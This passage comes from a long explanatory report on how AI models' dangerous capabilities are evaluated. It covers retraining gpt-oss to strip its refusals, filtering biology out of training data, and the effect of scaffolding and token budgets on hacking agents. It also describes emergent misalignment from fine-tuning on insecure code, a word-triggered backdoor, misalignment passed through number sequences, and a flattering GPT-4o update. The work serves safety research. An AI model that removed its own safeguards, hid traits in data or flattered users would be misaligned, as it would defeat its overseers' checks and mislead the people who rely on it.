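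Retraining barely improved performance in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on any test. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long series of steps, every model scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon on approaches that were working, rather than from a lack of hacking skill.

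The researchers also tried extra scaffolding and several other kinds of elicitation for cybersecurity, but none added more than four percentage points. Their scaffolds were simple, and they acknowledge that more elaborate ones have helped in other studies. They also had fairly little training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. A determined attacker might therefore do better.

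OpenAI didn't retrain the three rival open-weight models, which anybody could already download, so their scores understate what an attacker could get out of them. Retraining them too would presumably have narrowed the gap, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it probably was.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the retrained model had not reached High in either field.

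METR made 17 recommendations about the study, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. The recommendations led OpenAI, for example, to correct an early version of the test on laboratory procedures, which had overstated how well models performed, and to test every model again. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 working days, and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

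METR also asked what score would count as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see that retrained gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't check how far either model was from those thresholds.

### Marginal risk and the release decision

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other models to estimate its marginal risk, the harm it would add to what people could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) explains how to assess the marginal risk of open models against a baseline of closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, an open model might give accurate information about dangerous pathogens but add little risk if the same information is easy to find online.

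Kapoor and colleagues break the assessment into six steps. The assessor names a threat and the people who might carry it out, estimates the existing risk, and lists the existing defences. The assessor then looks for evidence of how much risk open models add, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. No step requires the assessor to consider what the developer built the model to do.

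When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. In their own two examples, they judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They judged the risk to be considerable for faked sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce and good defences were hard to find. The judgement about software flaws dates from early 2024 and shouldn't be applied to today's far more capable models.

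Wallace and colleagues say that marginal risk mattered more for gpt-oss than for OpenAI's earlier releases because the company could do so little once the weights were public. They found that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without a browser. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

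The weakness of this reasoning is that each release can raise the baseline for the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes seriously dangerous at 60 points on some test, that the best open-weight model scores 40, and that each new release adds 3 points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but the seventh release scores 61. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual increase and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. Their comparison with o3 served that purpose.

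Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method covers only threats that somebody has thought of and provides no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits. The method therefore isn't enough on its own to decide whether to release a model.

### How soon the results went out of date

The gpt-oss study compared models from mid-2025, and open-weight models have become more capable since then. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. In July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High capability in biology. If the gap stayed the same, open-weight models would have reached a similar level between January and July 2026.

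That is a rough inference, because the estimates date from 2024 and 2025 and ability in biology may not keep pace with general ability. But the reassuring result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about an open-weight model released now. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

Specialised biology models are often open too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis of 57 leading AI tools for biology. Of those the analysis classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

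Each new model needs its own retraining test, but very few developers have reported one. Casper and colleagues read the October 2025 documentation for ten of the year's most downloaded open-weight model families. Only OpenAI's mentioned tests of what people could do by altering the model. The other nine developers included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and Microsoft. Some of the nine may have run such tests without reporting them, but people deciding whether to build on their models had no results to look at.

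### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If retraining mostly brings out what a model already knows, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering the models' training text. Their software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of biology terms. The stricter version removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In the gentler version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and put the harmless ones back. This checking used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

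The researchers then trained small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch with and without the filters. They measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, through multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Someone who always picked the longest of the four answers would get 46% right, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model was never shown the options side by side.

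The filtered models knew much less about the unwanted topics and did about as well as the unfiltered ones on everything else. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood this far better than models whose safeguards had been added after the main training. Earlier safeguards of that sort had generally failed within a few hundred steps of retraining.

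The main rival safeguard also quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia, but the filtered models were unaffected. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on its product manuals could therefore weaken a safeguard by accident. IMDA warns app testers about this risk.

OpenAI had much less success when it removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After they removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability, so the cut seemed to have had no substantial effect.

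The studies differed in what they removed and what they measured, which helps reconcile their findings. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject, while OpenAI left half of several datasets in place, and a large model can probably learn a subject from half of a very large amount of data. OpenAI measured how much its model knew, and O'Brien and colleagues also measured how much knowledge retraining could restore.

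*Deep Ignorance* is the better-controlled experiment because its models differed mainly in their data, while gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in many ways. But it used small models and simple questions. Casper and colleagues, some of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that filtering can work but seems to depend on details that developers rarely publish.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model doesn't need to remember information the user can supply. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. A search tool could provide such passages, although a person could also read them without a model. When the researchers combined retraining with supplied passages, all the safeguards they tried failed.

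O'Brien and colleagues also say that 10,000 steps of retraining is not much. Theirs took about 17 hours on two processors, and an attacker who can do that can probably do more. They think good data may be harder to get than computing power. The harmless dataset and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would need rarer expertise.

In at least one case, however, researchers did find enough data. The developers of Evo 2, a model that learns from DNA sequences, left viruses known to infect people out of its training data. According to Chan and colleagues, other researchers later fine-tuned it on data from 110 of those viruses, and it then had a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity. For a model like this, "trained without human viruses" describes the version the developer released and may not be true of versions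 that others have modified.

### Why nobody can undo an open release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that many people used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people excessively, and outside testers found that it sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss, which had more than three million downloads a month when they were writing. If someone found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask websites to remove the old one, but it couldn't change or delete the copies people already had. Kapoor and colleagues add that users can keep passing copies to each other even if the developer objects.

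The developer also has no record of what people do with their copies of the model, so it can't start with a narrow evaluation and widen it as unexpected uses appear, as a company that hosts its own model can.

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing these risks, several of which concern testing. Most research has looked at fine-tuning, but people can alter a model in many other ways, and a safeguard that survives one kind of change may fail under another. Testing every combination would be impractical, and researchers don't yet know which ones a tester could safely skip. In tests by outside teams, the best safeguards designed to resist tampering have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues think enough retraining can defeat any safeguard, so developers can realistically aim only to make tampering harder.

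Models are also hard to track after release. Developers can build an identifying mark into a model, but ordinary changes to the model may make it undetectable. Hosting sites carry so many modified versions, including image models altered to produce sexual abuse material, that nobody can test them all.

One partial remedy is to release a model in stages. A developer can first give access to a small group, see what they do with it, and publish the weights only if it finds nothing alarming. This would give the developer some record of off-label use while it could still withhold the weights. However, a small group of invited users may not include anyone who means harm, so the record would be better for finding unexpected uses than hostile ones. None of the ten sets of documents that Casper and colleagues read mentioned a staged release.

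### When narrow training changes everything else

The experiments so far were mostly about what a model knows or can do. Fine-tuning can also change how a model tends to behave, and the change can spread well beyond the task in the training data. In the Nature paper *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with programming and received code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. As expected, the model learned to write insecure code, and did so more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

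The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers it said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideas or gave dangerous advice. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. The table gives the share of harmful answers they found and the highest rate from a later study by other researchers.

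| Model | Extra training | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| Smaller models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families | Bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice | Up to 40% |

The effect was weaker in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-4o, and Betley and colleagues report that it was nearly absent in less capable recent models. In the later study, larger models generally gave more harmful answers, except in the Gemma family. A developer who tested a fine-tuning recipe only on a small, cheap model could therefore miss harmful behavior that the same recipe would cause in a larger one.

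An evaluation limited to the retrained GPT-4o's intended use would consist of programming tasks. It would probably find the insecure code, but it would not include the question about ruling the world. Even the insecure code would sometimes look like a success, because companies fine-tune models to imitate attackers when testing their own defences and may want those models to write flawed or hostile code.

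A standard safety test that counts refusals might also miss the problem, because the retrained models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models that the researchers had trained to accept harmful requests complied with them, but didn't show the same broad misbehaviour when the questions were innocent.

The flawed code alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. When the researchers used the same code but had the user ask for it, for example for a security lesson, the model did not become broadly harmful, and neither did a model trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply. An assistant that secretly gives people flawed code is behaving badly, and the model may learn to behave badly more generally. Other researchers have found features inside models that support this idea, including one associated with toxic characters,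 but the cause is still an open question.

This sort of failure can be cheap to find if a tester looks outside the task. If a model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in ten questions is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

At a rate of 1%, the chance falls to about 10%, so a tester would need many more questions. The calculation also somewhat overstates the tester's chances, because the 20% is an average over eight questions that the researchers had selected. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirm in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehaviour is broad, but that some questions bring out much more of it than others. Ten varied questions are therefore likely to be a better test than one question asked ten times.

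Betley and colleagues got more harmful answers from models trained on insecure code when they asked for replies formatted as code, even from models that had seemed fine when answering in ordinary prose. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the request, and a tester who didn't know the word would have little chance of finding the problem. So it helps to know what a model was fine-tuned on, even when testing it for something else.

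There are good reasons to interpret the percentages cautiously. Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and making a disturbing statement about ruling the world is very different from doing harm. Betley and colleagues acknowledge that their tests may not predict how much damage a model could do in practice. Most of the training data in this research came from other AI models. In one study that used incorrect answers written by people, the models became broadly harmful but also incoherent, which users would be more likely to notice.

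Developers can also partly avoid the effect. One follow-up study found that at least 75% of the programming examples had to be insecure before the broad misbehaviour appeared, so a few bad examples in a company's data might have little effect. A small amount of further training on good examples reduced the misbehaviour considerably, even when those examples came from a different field. Stopping the training early was less promising, because the model was still getting better at the task when the misbehaviour began. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better in general. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning held some information about which questions it would later answer badly, which might eventually help testers choose what to ask.

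Checking the training data for bad examples would not always be enough. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers used the insecure-code examples to make a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with a known unpleasant association, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, although a person reading them would have seen only numbers.

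## Experiments that add tools, scaffolding or running time

Retraining a model takes data and some skill. People can also get more out of a model without changing its parameters, by connecting it to tools, giving it a memory, or letting it try again or work for longer.

With scaffolding, a model can act, see the result and correct its mistakes until it finishes the task or runs out of tokens. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues write that besides tools and this loop, a scaffold may include rules for what to keep in memory, written guides to particular kinds of task, calls to other models, and ways of choosing among several answers.

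The retailer's refund assistant has almost no tools, scaffolding or running time. If a tester shows it a faulty program and asks what is wrong, it reads the code once, writes a short reply and stops. The same model with a terminal could run the program, find that its first guess was wrong and keep working for hours. A low score for the refund assistant is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

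### Ten attempts at the same task

Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A tester who ran the task once would most likely record a failure, while somebody who tried ten times would probably get a solution.

The calculation is wrong if the attempts are correlated. A 10% success rate across a set of tasks may mean that the model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, in which case nine more attempts at each task would not raise the number solved. Most cases probably fall between this and full independence.

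The benefit of repeated attempts also depends on whether anyone can tell which one succeeded. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a patient with ten different diagnoses doesn't know which is right. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of whether agents can organise scattered information, measured the difference for one model. Combining three runs by consensus or majority vote raised the average score by at most half a point and used three times as many tokens. Using the answer key to pick the best run for each task raised it by 4.5 points.

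### Comparing the gains with extra training

By 2023 researchers had found many cheap ways to improve a finished model, but they had measured the gains on different tests. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, put these gains on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain:

CEG = C′ / C

C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the computing power needed to train a model that does as well without the addition as the first model does with it.

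In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem, and a copy that researchers had fine-tuned as a checker picked the one it rated highest. This did better than a model with 175 billion parameters and no checker, which had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train. The gain was therefore equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase in training computing power. Training the checker took about 0.05% as much computing power as training the original model, but each answer took about 200 times as much as before.

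Most of the additions studied had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and many more people can afford that than can afford to train a leading model.

The individual figures are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and the papers they drew on may have used tests that favoured each method. The gain can also look enormous because a bigger model would hardly do better on a particular test, and one of their estimates was 1.2 million. For agents the measure often doesn't work at all, because no amount of training lets a model browse the web without a browser. It may therefore not show what a terminal adds to the retailer's model.

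### What $36 added to a hacking agent

An attacker can use the agent itself to improve the agent. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton, measured how much an agent could improve this way on a small budget, without help from experts or a stronger model. The study tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, on 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high school students. In each puzzle the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, so it can check immediately whether it has succeeded.

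The basic agent solved 58% of the puzzles on a single attempt. The researchers then tried five kinds of improvement, with a limit of eight hours on one high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36. The best raised the success rate to above 80%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Having the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure, based on what had gone wrong, worked better than simply trying again, though extra attempts and longer runs also helped.

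Fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful runs improved its results on new puzzles too. But training it on those runs for longer made its answers less varied and reduced its gains from repeated attempts.

Much of the improvement depended on the agent being able to start again. An attacker who has copied a program can try to break it as often as he likes, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues found that a small budget improved results much less when the agent had only one chance. The gains also shrank as they allowed more attempts and longer runs, partly because the agent sometimes got stuck repeating the same command.

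These were school-level puzzles and the model is now old, so the 40% figure shouldn't be applied to current models or real networks. OpenAI's elicitation work on gpt-oss, for example, added no more than four percentage points in cybersecurity. But a tester who runs an agent only once is clearly leaving out things that almost any attacker could try.

### Letting a model run for longer

Extra running time used to make little difference because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that this changed with models released from November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on its work with the security firm Irregular, reports that newer models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Agents solved about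 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000. This is a lot for a small research group but very little for a company that has just trained a leading model. An attacker interested in one target could easily afford a $10 run.

AISI found something similar in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to its paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

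Results in other subjects were very different. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the same simple scaffold and much larger budgets than usual on five tests outside cybersecurity. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget beyond the upper end of the usual range.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tried | Average gain (points) |
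|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages hide large differences between models, and the mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems. Gains in software are small partly because testers already allow large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports an increase of about 25% on the two software tests when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On medical conversations, a budget more than 600 times the usual one made almost no difference. Keeping tests of chatbots that give medical advice short may therefore make little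 difference to what they find.

AISI's explanation is that running time helps most where an agent can check its work. McFadyen and colleagues tested this by letting models submit answers repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was right and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates what someone without an answer key would get, because the researchers counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, while that person would have to pick one. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

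They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. Using ten shorter runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. The newest models generally gained less from this, and some did worse. A tester who relies on many short runs may therefore underestimate a model that performs well in long runs.

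The token budget for a test can change its conclusion about risk. AISI measures an agent's time horizon in hacking by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest tasks first. If a rule required extra safeguards at eight hours, these models would need them only if tested with the larger budget.

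### Where better scaffolding made no clear difference

METR (2026) found much less reason for concern about its own measurements, which mostly involve software tasks. Critics had suspected that METR's simple scaffolds understated what models could do in Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have refined for their own models. In February 2026 METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and found no statistically significant difference from its usual scaffolds. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat the usual scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex did so in 14.5%. Raising the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed the result.

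The commercial scaffolds were built for interactive use, in which people normally check the work as it proceeds, whereas METR's agents work alone. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though there was no user. A product that developers have tuned for its intended use isn't necessarily the best way to find out what the model can do without supervision.

METR's result conflicts with AISI's less than it first appears to, because METR started from 8 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues also found small gains on software tests beyond that level. METR also tested only two models, both from 2025. Together, the results suggest that testers need a competent scaffold and a large token budget, but that improving the scaffold further may add little.

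It is less clear how large the budget should be. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* objects that people often get more working time than the agents they are compared with, including four times as much on PaperBench, a test of reproducing AI research. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed comparing people and agents at equal cost and finding the budget at which people become the better value. That would help predict when companies will hand over work to agents. For misuse, the budget should depend on what potential attackers could spend, from people with little money to well-funded groups.

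### Language models that operate protein design tools

Biologists use specialised tools called biological AI models (BAIMs) to propose new proteins and predict their shapes. Using them well has normally taken expertise, so a language model that can operate them might open them to many more people. Testers had mostly assessed BAIMs and language models separately, but Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) tested them together in *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*.

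The benchmark covers the redesign of a viral protein on a computer, and the researchers withheld the details that could help someone misuse it. The benchmark has one planning task and eight steps, each scored from 0 to 1. The researchers ran every task ten times with each of 15 language models. Eleven human experts also did three of the tasks without AI assistants, with time limits of one to four hours.

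| Task | Human experts | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the work | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Use a design tool | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Choose the best designs | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The two strongest models planned the work and judged the results better than the experts did, and came close to them or matched them at using the tool. But they were much less reliable over the whole process. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on all eight steps. Multiplying its rates of perfect scores gives

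1 × 1 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.027,

or about a 3% chance of getting everything right in one run. Repeated attempts would help less here than in hacking, because nobody can be sure that a design works until a laboratory has made and tested the protein.

Two open-weight models scored poorly at using the design tool because they stopped early, a problem that has little to do with biology. DeepSeek V3.2 usually stopped early and averaged 0.29 overall, but it averaged 0.97 when it continued. Kimi K2 averaged 0.48 overall and 0.96 when it continued. The higher averages come from only a few runs, and Cai and colleagues didn't try to fix the problem, but a scaffold that prompted the models to continue might have made both look far more capable.

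Seven of the 15 models, including several newer than Claude Sonnet 4, refused every task, so the benchmark provides no evidence of what they could do. It also didn't test whether models could install the tools or recover from their own mistakes, because the researchers installed the tools and supplied the correct results of earlier steps. They didn't compare each model's performance with and without the tools, so ABLE shows that some language models can operate these tools, but not how much the tools help.

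### A general model that turned out to be good at hacking

Making a model better at ordinary work sometimes gives it a hazardous skill. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a "striking leap" in the model's scores on many tests. The model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour.

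This is not very surprising in hindsight, because a programmer who understands code well enough to repair it can often see how to break it. But a tester who knew only that people would use the model for programming and office work might have checked just whether its code ran and its summaries were accurate. Anthropic did look for hacking ability, and at first it gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

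Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on whether Anthropic was exaggerating, as some people thought. It treated finding a flaw in software separately from exploiting the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. The research group combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about exploiting flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), which Epoch AI concluded was a real jump.

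Part of the disagreement arose because two versions of the model had the same name. An early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that organisations received in April was much better. Some of the tests were also too easy to separate the best models. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its hacking suite with only 2.5 million tokens, so more tokens could hardly have raised their scores on those tasks.

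The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on searching. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

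Elsewhere it seems to have raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, partly because it could test whether a suspected flaw was real by trying to exploit it. That could matter a great deal, since people have limited time to review its reports. To find out how much of the rise came from the model and how much from the money, researchers would need to run old and new models on the same software with the same budget.

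The period in which only a few companies had such models was short. *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026) reports that by then open models could also break into a weakly defended company network without human help.

### Tools that nobody has built yet

All of these experiments used existing tools. Evaluators can't test a model with tools that don't exist yet, and Cai and colleagues expect tests of particular tools to go out of date quickly. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that evaluators should go back to testing models for their intended use, where they at least know which tools the model will have.

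Evaluators can cover many future tools without predicting each one by testing a model with general tools. A model that can use a terminal, search the web and write its own programs can probably learn to operate much of what people will build later. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best additions available and treating the result as a lower bound. AISI now tries to raise the budget until the model stops solving more tasks. If the budget runs out first, a tester can report that the score was still rising, which is more useful than reporting the score alone.

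Developers can allow for some of what the tests miss by adding a safety margin, which means applying safeguards before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. METR (2024) suggested a margin to cover improvements that the developer makes before the next round of tests, or that outsiders make, especially if someone steals the weights. Davidson and colleagues give the example of Anthropic, which in 2023 counted a dangerous task as passed if a model succeeded only 10% of the time. This threshold is less cautious than it may look, because a model with a 10% success rate has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and someone with a way to check the attempts could pick out the success.

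The size of the margin is easier to justify for running time than for tools. AISI found that success in hacking tasks rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points for each, so 100 million tokens should give about 35%. This trend can't continue forever, but it gives the tester a basis for an estimate. There is no such trend for a new kind of tool, so that part of the margin is mostly judgement. If the margin is too wide, the developer will restrict a useful model unnecessarily.

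Regular retesting reduces the need to guess about future tools. A company that hosts its own model can retest it every few months, or whenever someone releases a much better scaffold, and restrict access if the results show more risk than expected. It can also watch for users who are building something dangerous, which Davidson and colleagues say would justify a smaller safety margin. The retailer should ask for a new test if it gives its refund assistant a terminal. With an open-weight model, a later test is useful for little more than warning the people who defend networks, so the developer has to allow for future tools before release.

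## Trials that measure what people can do with a model

Retraining a model or giving it better tools can show how capable it might become, but many of the harms evaluators worry about also require a person to ask the right questions, judge the answers and do the physical work. To measure how much a model helps, researchers can randomly assign people to work with the model or with only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, and compare how well the two groups do. The difference is called uplift. Medicine has some of the clearest examples, because researchers have given the same cases to the model alone and to doctors using it.

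### Doctors with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American doctors in late 2023 and gave each an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so the model couldn't have seen them in training. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual references, and the other half had only the references. For each case, a doctor named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The graders, who didn't know which group a doctor was in, scored all of this, not just the final diagnosis.

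Access to GPT-4 improved the doctors' scores little or not at all, although GPT-4 on its own scored much higher than they did. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for doctors without it, an estimated difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 alone, using a prompt they had refined beforehand, it scored 92%. They estimated that this was 16 points better than the doctors without it, with a wide interval of 2 to 30.

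The trial supports only the conclusion that the doctors gained little or nothing. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The trial also didn't test why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Many had hardly any practice, since 29 of the 50 had never used such a model or used one less than once a month.

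A year later, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave the same cases to 70 doctors and scored the doctors the same way, but changed how they worked with the model. The study used a customised GPT-4 that assessed the case itself, compared its assessment with the doctor's, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised both assessments. A facilitator also showed the doctors how to paste the whole case into the chat.

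The 27 doctors in one group could use the model from the start and averaged 85%. The 43 doctors in the other group averaged 75% using conventional resources, then 82% after consulting the model. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than either group.

The new workflow probably produced a good part of the benefit, but perhaps not all of it. Doctors were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and 16% of those in the first trial used AI at least weekly, compared with 39% in the second. The second trial also had no separate control group. The 75% came from the same doctors' first answers, and some of them might have improved just by looking at the case again.

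A better model is a less likely explanation, because GPT-4's ability on these cases had barely changed. Its median score when working alone was 92% in the first trial and 89.5% in the second. The benefit to doctors rose from about 2 points to between 7 and 10, and a test of the model alone would not have shown this increase.

The workflow also affected the model's answers. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the doctor's opinion, but it didn't reliably do so. When doctors answered first, the model's list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases. When the model went first, its list included all three diagnoses of a doctor from the other group only 3% of the time. Consulting the model could also make doctors' answers worse. In the second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps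 rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

Results depend on the task as well as the workflow. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial, also using ordinary GPT-4 and starting in late 2023, in which 92 doctors decided how to manage a patient's care instead of diagnosing what was wrong. This time, the doctors with the model scored higher than those without it. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that a clinician and an AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

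Models have improved a lot since GPT-4. In October 2026, Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in Science of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that can ask for more information, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results arrive. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors working individually found it in 36% of cases with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

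The results are striking, but the comparison didn't measure uplift because no doctor in it worked with the system. The cases were also simulations, and the study did not compare the system with specialist teams or track patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them independently. Until someone tests doctors who use the system, the trials with GPT-4 are a good reason not to assume that those doctors would also reach 83%.

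### Novices in a laboratory

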